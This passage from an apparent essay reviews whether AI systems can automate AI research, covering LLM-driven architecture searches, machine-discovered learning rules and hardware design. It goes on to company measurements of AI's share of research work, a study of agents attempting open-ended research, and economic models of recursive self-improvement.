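FusionGatedFIRNet's lead of 0.97 points over DeltaNet is small compared with the noise in these benchmarks. On one benchmark of only 120 reading questions, DeltaNet answered 48 correctly and Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement, answered 42. That six-question difference shifts the overall average by 0.36 points, which is more than Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet. The ratio behind "nearly three times the gain of Mamba2" is therefore unreliable, because both gains are small and noisy. FusionGatedFIRNet is still probably better than DeltaNet, since it also had about 7% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, on Wikipedia text.

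The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the final benchmarks that the search had also used to choose among designs, and by 0.29 points on six that it had not used. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which would probably have narrowed the gap. The main comparison includes no ordinary transformer, so it doesn't show whether any of these designs could replace one.

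Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they concluded that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But success meant beating fixed human baselines, so a search that never improved and succeeded once in every 17 attempts would show the same trend. Better evidence of progress is that the 50 best candidates kept improving in both error and benchmark scores throughout the search.

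An LLM also sorted the parts of every design by origin. It traced about 52% to published papers and 38% to lessons from the system's own experiments, and classed 10% as original. Among the 105 winners, the original share was 6.6%. The researchers regard this as sensible in such a specialised field. The transformer was also made mostly from known parts, but it dropped recurrence, and none of ASI-Arch's winners made a change that bold. They mostly added gates and convolutions, two of the most common parts in the field, to a design still recognisable as DeltaNet.

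### Searches that mix architectures

Genesys had more room to combine designs. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes the system, which was built at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI to search for a new block, the unit that a language model repeats many times. Genesys represented each existing block, such as those of GPT, Mamba2 and RWKV6 (a modern recurrent network), as a tree of smaller units. An LLM could replace one unit, join units from two blocks or write a whole block from scratch. It could also consult a library of 297 papers. A second LLM looked for flaws in each idea before the system tested it.

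Getting the LLM to write working code was the main difficulty. When it wrote one unit at a time, with automatic checks after each, the share of attempts that produced a valid design was about 86 percentage points higher than when it wrote the whole block at once.

Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, many with 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. It scored each design by its average result across several benchmarks and model sizes. The best beat comparable GPT-2 and Mamba2 models on six of nine common benchmarks. If each benchmark were a coin toss between two equally good designs, a given design would win at least six of nine about 25% of the time. Genesys also had about a thousand designs to choose from, so its result is weak evidence that LLMs can produce better architectures, though it does show that they can produce competitive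 ones.

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, reported larger gains from two systems. In the first, AIRA-Compose, 11 AI agents had 24 hours to arrange known kinds of layer. The agents tested models with millions of weights, and the researchers then scaled the best arrangements up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The resulting 14 architectures were either transformers or mixtures of transformer and Mamba layers. At 1 billion weights, the best transformer was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2, and the best mixture was 3.8% more accurate.

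The comparison also included designs from *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a more conventional automated search developed at Meta for the same kind of mixture. Li and Talwalkar's result makes this a useful check, because a clever search should beat a simpler one that uses similar parts. One of the agents' transformers improved with scale 71% faster than Composer's best transformer, and one of their mixtures improved 37% faster than Composer's best mixture. The LLMs therefore seem to have added something beyond the available parts.

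In the second system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms instead of arranging existing layers. On two tests of long texts, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. The agents did better at arranging layers that people had invented than at inventing new ones, but this comparison is rough because the two systems faced different tests.

### Learning rules and training code

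A machine can also design how a network learns. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including David Silver, published a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule in *Nature*. Human researchers normally decide what a game-playing network should learn to predict, such as the total future reward. Oh and colleagues used a second network, the meta-network, to set most of what the first network learned to predict.

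The game-playing network, with weights θ, chose actions and also produced lists of numbers that had no set meaning. The meta-network, with weights φ, looked at what had happened in the game and produced a target for each output. Training had two loops:

- inner loop: θ (new) = θ − η × (slope of the distance between outputs and targets)
- outer loop: φ (new) = φ + κ × (slope of the reward that the updated player earns)

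In the inner loop, the player learns from the targets. In the outer loop, the software adjusts the meta-network so that its targets produce better players. Here κ is a step size, like η. The rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games beat every published human-designed rule on the standard Atari benchmark, including the one in MuZero. It also beat several strong human-designed rules on games that weren't used to discover it. The rule improved when the researchers used a larger and more varied set of games to discover it.

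This result best supports the view that AI can invent ways to learn. The winning rule relies on predictions that no person specified, and it beat rules that experts had refined for years, on a benchmark those experts cared about. The system used no LLM and needed no research taste, only many games and a clear reward. However, both loops use gradient descent, and people chose the games and the form of the meta-network. Unlike most research, games also provide plentiful rewards that software can check.

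AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, works on almost any program that can be scored automatically. Gemini models propose changes to the code, software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. It also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That is a useful saving because training is very expensive, but Gemini's architecture and learning algorithm stayed the same.

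People often restrict such systems further. *ArchAgent* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design part of a computer chip. AlphaEvolve could in principle rewrite any code in the chip simulator, but the researchers let it change only the rule that decides which data to remove from a cache, a small, fast memory. They scored each rule mainly by how many instructions the simulated chip completed per cycle.

Agents also do well at speeding up small training runs. In the Autoresearch benchmark, an agent edits the program that trains a small language model, aiming for the lowest error within a fixed training time. The error is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text. Pepe and colleagues report that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968, lower than the best published value at the time. The task is close to what people do in the NanoGPT speedrun,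 and it gives agents just as little reason to replace the transformer.

### A processor based on a model from 1990

In November 2026 Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced that its AI agents had designed a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Processor design affects learning systems indirectly, because existing chips can hold back an architecture that doesn't suit them, a problem known as the hardware lottery. If AI could quickly design good chips for unusual kinds of computation, it would reduce this problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company wants to work with AI developers on chips for their particular workloads.

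Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. A program is a graph, and the chip computes by repeatedly rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can rewrite many of them at once, and the order doesn't affect the answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* gives the example of placing five queens on a 5-by-5 chessboard so that none can attack another. The search takes 3,183 small operations, but the longest chain that must run in order has 262, so on average about 12 operations can run at once without the programmer arranging it.

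According to the company, the agents started from "zero architectural priors", read papers, and chose the concept themselves. They wrote a precise specification that a proof checker could test and built a software model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster than simulating the circuit. They then tried 58 improvements and kept 37. In their design, idle parts of the chip take spare work from their neighbours, which the company says no human specified. But software engineers have used this technique, called work stealing, since at least the 1990s, so the agents may have read about it.

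| Workloads | Performance per watt against a conventional core |
|---|---|
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02 times |
| 15 held back until the end | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |
| Worst result | 1.15 times |

These are the company's own figures for a simulated chip that nobody has manufactured. The company cites legal reasons for not naming the comparison core, which is a simple type that runs instructions in order. It has not yet compared Frostbite with the larger, more capable cores that can reorder instructions. The lower result on the 15 held-back workloads is more trustworthy than the average, and it would still be a large gain if a manufactured chip matched it.

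If the claims hold up, Frostbite is a case of AI reviving a human idea that few people were using, though it was not entirely forgotten. Tom's Hardware reports that Frostbite's programs are written in Vine, a language that a British startup, Tendrils Compute, is also developing for its own highly parallel processor.

### How large the changes are

| Search | What it was free to change | Place on the ladder of paradigm sizes |
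|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | The whole learning program | Rediscovered gradient-trained networks |
| ASI-Arch | One layer of a linear-attention network | Tweak |
| Genesys | The repeated block of a language model | Between a tweak and a new architecture |
| AIRA-Compose | The order and mix of known layers | Between a tweak and a new architecture |
| AIRA-Design | The attention mechanism and the training code | Tweak |
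| Oh and colleagues | What a game-playing network learns to predict | New training method |
| AlphaEvolve, in Gemini's training | How chips carry out the calculations | None, since the design stays the same |
| Frostbite | A processor and its instructions | None, since it is hardware |

None of these systems has found a new architecture that beats the transformer as clearly as the transformer beat the LSTM. The most significant change on the list, the new training method, came from a specialised system rather than an LLM that reads papers and proposes ideas.

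The newer searches can't find a replacement for gradient descent because their rules exclude one. Genesys rejects any block through which software can't compute gradients, and ASI-Arch trains every candidate with the same standard optimizer. Their failure to find a replacement is therefore no evidence about whether an AI could. They provide slightly stronger evidence about whether an AI could invent a better architecture trained by gradient descent, because Genesys let the LLM write a block from scratch and the best results were still only competitive with human designs. But those results came from LLMs of 2025 or earlier, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that newer ones would have better ideas.

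### Do small gains survive at large scale?

A search has to test many candidates, so it tests them on small models. Training a model takes roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of word fragments in the training data, measured in operations. By this estimate, ASI-Arch's final tests used about 1.2 × 10^20 operations each. Training GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, took about 170,000 times as many, by Byrnes's figure.

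The results from Xu and colleagues already suggest that the designs' leads over DeltaNet shrink somewhat. The next table gives each lead in percentage points, averaged over the same seven benchmarks.

| Model size | FusionGatedFIRNet (AI design) | Gated DeltaNet (human design) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| 340 million weights | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion weights | +1.4 | −0.9 |

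The largest models also trained on 15 times as much text, so the drop may come from the extra text as well as the extra size. Luck probably explains some of it too. With 500 questions per benchmark in the exploration stage and about 37% of answers correct, chance alone typically moves a seven-benchmark average by about 0.8 points. If all 1,773 designs had been equally good, the luckiest might have scored almost 3 points above its true level. That is an upper estimate, because every design answered the same questions and some of the luck cancels out. Even so, picking the highest scores favors lucky designs, whose scores tend to fall when they are retested.

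HyenaMAFR had the best benchmark score at 20 million weights but was about average among the 105 winners at 340 million. The design that scored best at 340 million had scored 3.7 points below HyenaMAFR at 20 million. The designs' lower training error is harder to attribute to chance. FusionGatedFIRNet's error was 0.15 below DeltaNet's at 20 million weights and still 0.10 below it at 340 million.

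A real advantage can also disappear if the new design improves more slowly with scale. Suppose that a design cuts the reducible error by 5% in a small test, but the exponent in its scaling law is 0.045 instead of 0.050. The old design catches up when computation has grown by a factor of

(1/0.95)^(1/0.005) ≈ 28,500

At GPT-4's scale, the new design would perform worse than the old one. Designs that start badly but improve faster as they get larger would fail ASI-Arch's first test, so the search would never train them at a larger size.

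But such gains don't always shrink. *Primer*, a 2021 paper by David So and colleagues at Google, reported an automated search over the basic operations in a transformer. Most of the gain came from two small changes, one of which was to square the output of a common activation function. Their advantage grew with computation. At 1.9 billion weights, the modified transformer matched an ordinary one's performance with a third of the training computation. The squared activation function found by the search was later used in the NanoGPT speedrun and in Nemotron-4, an Nvidia model with 340 billion weights.

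LLM agents have had some success too. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and the author of nanochat, let an agent adjust nanochat's training for about two days in March 2026. He reported that it found about 20 useful changes on a 12-layer model and that all still helped with 24 layers. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%. The design rules that ASI-Arch drew from its winners also improved three other families of network, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The largest gain was in the family most similar to DeltaNet.

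Pepe and colleagues make the boldest claim about scale. They report that one of their transformers improves 54% faster than Llama 3.2 as computation grows. If this means that the exponent in its scaling law is 54% larger, each 1,000-fold increase in computation would multiply the new design's efficiency advantage by about 11. That would be the same kind of advance as the move from LSTMs to transformers. But such a gain would be surprising from a rearrangement of known layers, and a slope measured on models of up to 3 billion weights may not hold for much larger ones. A company could settle the question by training a few models of 30 billion weights or more with each design.

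Human tweaks often fail at this stage too. When Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in a shared setup in 2021, most made no meaningful difference. The objection therefore applies to small-scale research in general, and it favors humans only if they are better at guessing which ideas will last. AI agents can at least test more ideas for the same money, provided the tests stay cheap.

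### People still choose the goal and the score

In all of these searches, people decided what to improve and how to measure it, and they built the procedure around the AI. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that works like AlphaEvolve, giving each the same LLM and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. The best ASI-Arch design cut the error by 6.4%, against 0.9% for OpenEvolve. ASI-Arch did better because of the checks, notes and stages that people had designed for this problem.

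AI can already do some of that work. In another test, GPT-5.5 searched the literature and assembled the library of notes itself. The best design from that run scored 2.55 out of 3, close to the 2.52 and 2.43 from two runs with the human-made library. Three runs are too few to show which library is better.

People chose the goal, but this hardly matters for the order claim because beating the transformer is such an obvious goal. It is a much stronger objection to treating these results as evidence for research dominance, which includes choosing questions, because a system that makes 1,773 attempts to improve DeltaNet doesn't have to decide whether DeltaNet is worth improving.

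Choosing a score also takes judgement, because a search will exploit any flaw in it. In ASI-Arch, the simplest way to get a very low error would be to let the model see the next word it is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore discarded any design whose error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, and ran a stricter check on the larger models. That rule makes sense when looking for small improvements, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size unless someone looked at the rejected designs.

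A different paradigm might look like a failure on the same score. ASI-Arch's first test judges each design after training on a billion word fragments. It would eliminate the kind of brain-like learner Byrnes expects, because that learner would be unimpressive early on. Finding such a learner would require a score on which it does well early, and nobody yet knows what that score should be.

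## How much AI research machines now do, and what limits the feedback

In the architecture searches, people chose the goal and the score before the machine started, but most research begins without either. Somebody has to choose a question, form a hypothesis, write the code, run the experiments, judge the results and persuade other researchers. AI systems now do much of the coding and experimenting at the leading AI companies, but people still choose nearly all the questions and decide which results matter. Supporters of the sufficiency claim expect this help to speed up AI research so much that AI soon learns to do the rest.

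### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. The median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year.

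These figures count running time and cost, whether or not the work was useful. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, they show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's success rates are more informative, but they include tasks in which people helped. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

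OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their text. This is weak evidence of how little planning they do, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, a figure meant to cover the rest of the job as well as coding. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 narrow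 types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, and none had reached AL5.

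The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February. The rise probably reflects real improvement, but a scale with fixed steps can exaggerate it. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in reliability would have moved them all up. The share is also a poor measure of importance, since one decision about which idea to scale up can matter more than a thousand well-run tests.

Anthropic has relied on staff surveys too. In a May 2026 review of the company's risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the questions' wording and level of detail, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

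### Two research questions without an answer key

AI agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks that software can score. Wen and colleagues (2026), for example, had agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed a human baseline. This kind of supervision is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

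Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each to an agent. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas an LLM can adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

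Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing GPU servers that kept crashing. They also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had asked colleagues beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the 11 who answered expected they would. People had to repair one fault in the agent software. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite.

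The agents were also good at forming hypotheses, and the original authors said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had tested their best ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the ideas when results were weak. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found none that worked, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

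AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running the different experiment they needed. They did report their results honestly. One agent's comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim, and the agent included the negative result in the paper.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would succeed across AI research. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults were plain, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a run on one of the questions. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study is better evidence of where AI was weak in mid-2026 than of how long the weakness will last.

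The agents were also poor at persuading peers. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One had no figures in its main text, whereas the human paper on the same question had 15.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The startup Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had passed peer review at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. But Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance,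 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

### Can AI learn research taste?

Agents that notice a paper's faults but can't fix them lack research taste more than knowledge. The experiment's AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with the human experts'. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its judgement as a reward in training. But as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

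*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports some evidence that AI's research taste is improving. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The paper also cites Si and colleagues (2025), who found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones.

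Neither result shows that AI can direct a project. The agents that failed on the NeurIPS questions also had good initial ideas and made many sensible decisions, but they gave up on the best ideas too early and never went back to them. Someone who judged each decision separately might have missed this mistake, because dropping an idea after a failed test often looks reasonable.

### The feedback loop in one number

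A simple model shows what could happen if AI eventually did all the research. Suppose each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Software efficiency is how much developers can get out of a given amount of computation, and r measures the return on research.

When AI supplies the effort, twice the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. To double efficiency again, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

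2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If it is below 1, they slow down, because good ideas get harder to find more quickly than the AI researchers improve.

Forethought estimated that the efficiency of LLM software was doubling about every six months, which gives a starting point for the table.

| r | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Seventh doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
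|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 17.5 years |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after about 29 months. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so the model must become inaccurate before then, but efficiency could still rise enormously first.

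Fully automating research is therefore not enough for runaway progress. As in Chollet's model, deep learning alone could still produce AI that surpasses humans at research and invents new learning paradigms if progress slowed, but AI would take longer to fix its remaining weaknesses.

Forethought concluded in 2025 that r is probably above 1, because AI software seemed to be improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. But computing power for experiments was growing as well, and a calculation that counts only people gives them credit for what the extra chips contributed. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both. They use the formula

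r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

They estimate that research effort roughly triples each year, since both staff and chips grow at about that rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency also triples each year, so r is about 1.

The paper also lists other estimates of the efficiency gain, including one by Whitfill and colleagues (2025). Putting each into the same formula, still assuming that effort triples, gives very different results.

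| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 2.10 |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing; the higher ones, for instance, include improvements made after the initial training. But nobody can yet say whether the true value is above or below 1. It could also fall if companies stopped adding chips, because the transformer's advantage seems to have grown with scale.

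### How strong is the loop now?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the strength of today's feedback loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on the index's past relation to computation, doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points must double research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts this threshold at about 15% more effort per point.

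They then estimate the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the fourfold gain is real, which they doubt, it is only about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases effort by only about 50%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

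But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the return has been rising. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the most recent models.

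METR published a newer estimate in November 2026, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Argentine report *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in Diario Popular, gives the likely range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research and development, but it was very unsure of that share. It didn't think growth in computing power explained the change.

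This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. Globaia notes that the trend relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and includes unreleased models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

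METR found that AI was still mainly an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. According to his summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but the pace could increase further. A doubling of the pace also isn't enough to show that progress now sustains itself, because better tools can raise the pace once and then it levels off unless they keep improving fast enough.

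In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Overall progress could still be only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The unchanged part would then make up about 90% of the new total, so even much faster coding would bring little further gain.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

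### Lambert's case for brakes

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in 2025 that AI research would get easier and faster but would not accelerate explosively. He was responding to AI 2027, which forecasts that research will speed up from twice its normal pace to 100 times or more. He thinks that would require code and computing efficiency to be the only constraints on researchers. In his experience, researchers also spend a lot of time looking through data, developing intuitions and starting large training runs on a hunch. AI systems instead make many quick attempts to improve a narrow score. These attempts make a model somewhat better, but he doubts they would ever have led anyone to train GPT-3.

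Lambert's example comes from his work on the model Tülu 3. The team added a small set of machine-written examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and its mathematics and reasoning improved too. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily improving a score. An automated laboratory might make more such finds because it can run more experiments and test each model on everything, but somebody would still have to recognise which surprises were worth following up.

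Lambert also doubted that companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power when human teams already compete for it. Companies have since moved somewhat in that direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it may have started out tiny. Lambert's claim that AI was not accelerating in the areas people measured also looks weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic. His point about hunches has held up better, since the agents on the NeurIPS questions failed at this kind of judgement.

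*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes another limit. Benson-Tilsen's point about the parts of research that AI can't speed up also applies to the software itself. If AI can improve only some of the processes used in training a model, the others soon take up most of the computation. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve those too. According to the paper, AI should help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures.

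The NanoGPT speedrun seems to fit that expectation. Interviews with contributors suggest that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Agents find their first improvements for less, but their gains level off after a few thousand dollars. Still, an agent doing cheap tuning to raise a score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and AI could then improve quickly in fields where data is scarce.

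### Experiments that only work at scale

Computing power for experiments may be the hardest limit to overcome. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. Researchers also find uses for whatever computation they have. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, computation for those experiments fell by 59% in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

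This limit is much tighter for a new paradigm than for tuning. An experimental budget of 2 × 10^25 operations, about what GPT-4's training used, would cover roughly 170,000 tests the size of ASI-Arch's final ones. A search for small improvements could then find many even if almost every test failed. But if an idea's benefits appear only at 1% of GPT-4's training compute, the same budget allows just 100 tests. If each idea has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of finding any that work is about 10%. Having a million AI researchers propose ideas wouldn't help, because the laboratory could still test only 100.

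If better taste let the researchers pick ideas with a one-in-100 chance of success, the same 100 tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Without it, the laboratory would need about ten times the budget to do as well. An AI with better taste than people could therefore make up for scarce computation, and people would lose their main advantage in the search.

AI would have to acquire this taste before anyone had run the experiments it could learn it from. Transformer research provides thousands of small examples of what works, but hardly any of ideas that failed in small tests and succeeded in large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computation for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

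Forethought also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubled every six months, a laboratory could run the same test with a sixteenth of the compute after two years. This works well for improvements to existing models, but a radically different method might benefit much less, because many of the savings come from techniques that suit the transformer. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, partly as a guide to how fast software might improve after a paradigm shift. On large problems, nearly half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

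Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. If it took three months to train, test and deploy each new model, the AI doing the research would always be at least three months out of date. The doubling times in the top row of the table would then shrink more slowly.

An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different kinds of ideas than human researchers have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept adding computation. If they had expected no more chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that learn well in small training runs. An AI in that position could test many such methods because each test would take little computation, and it might find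 an architecture that people had little reason to look for.
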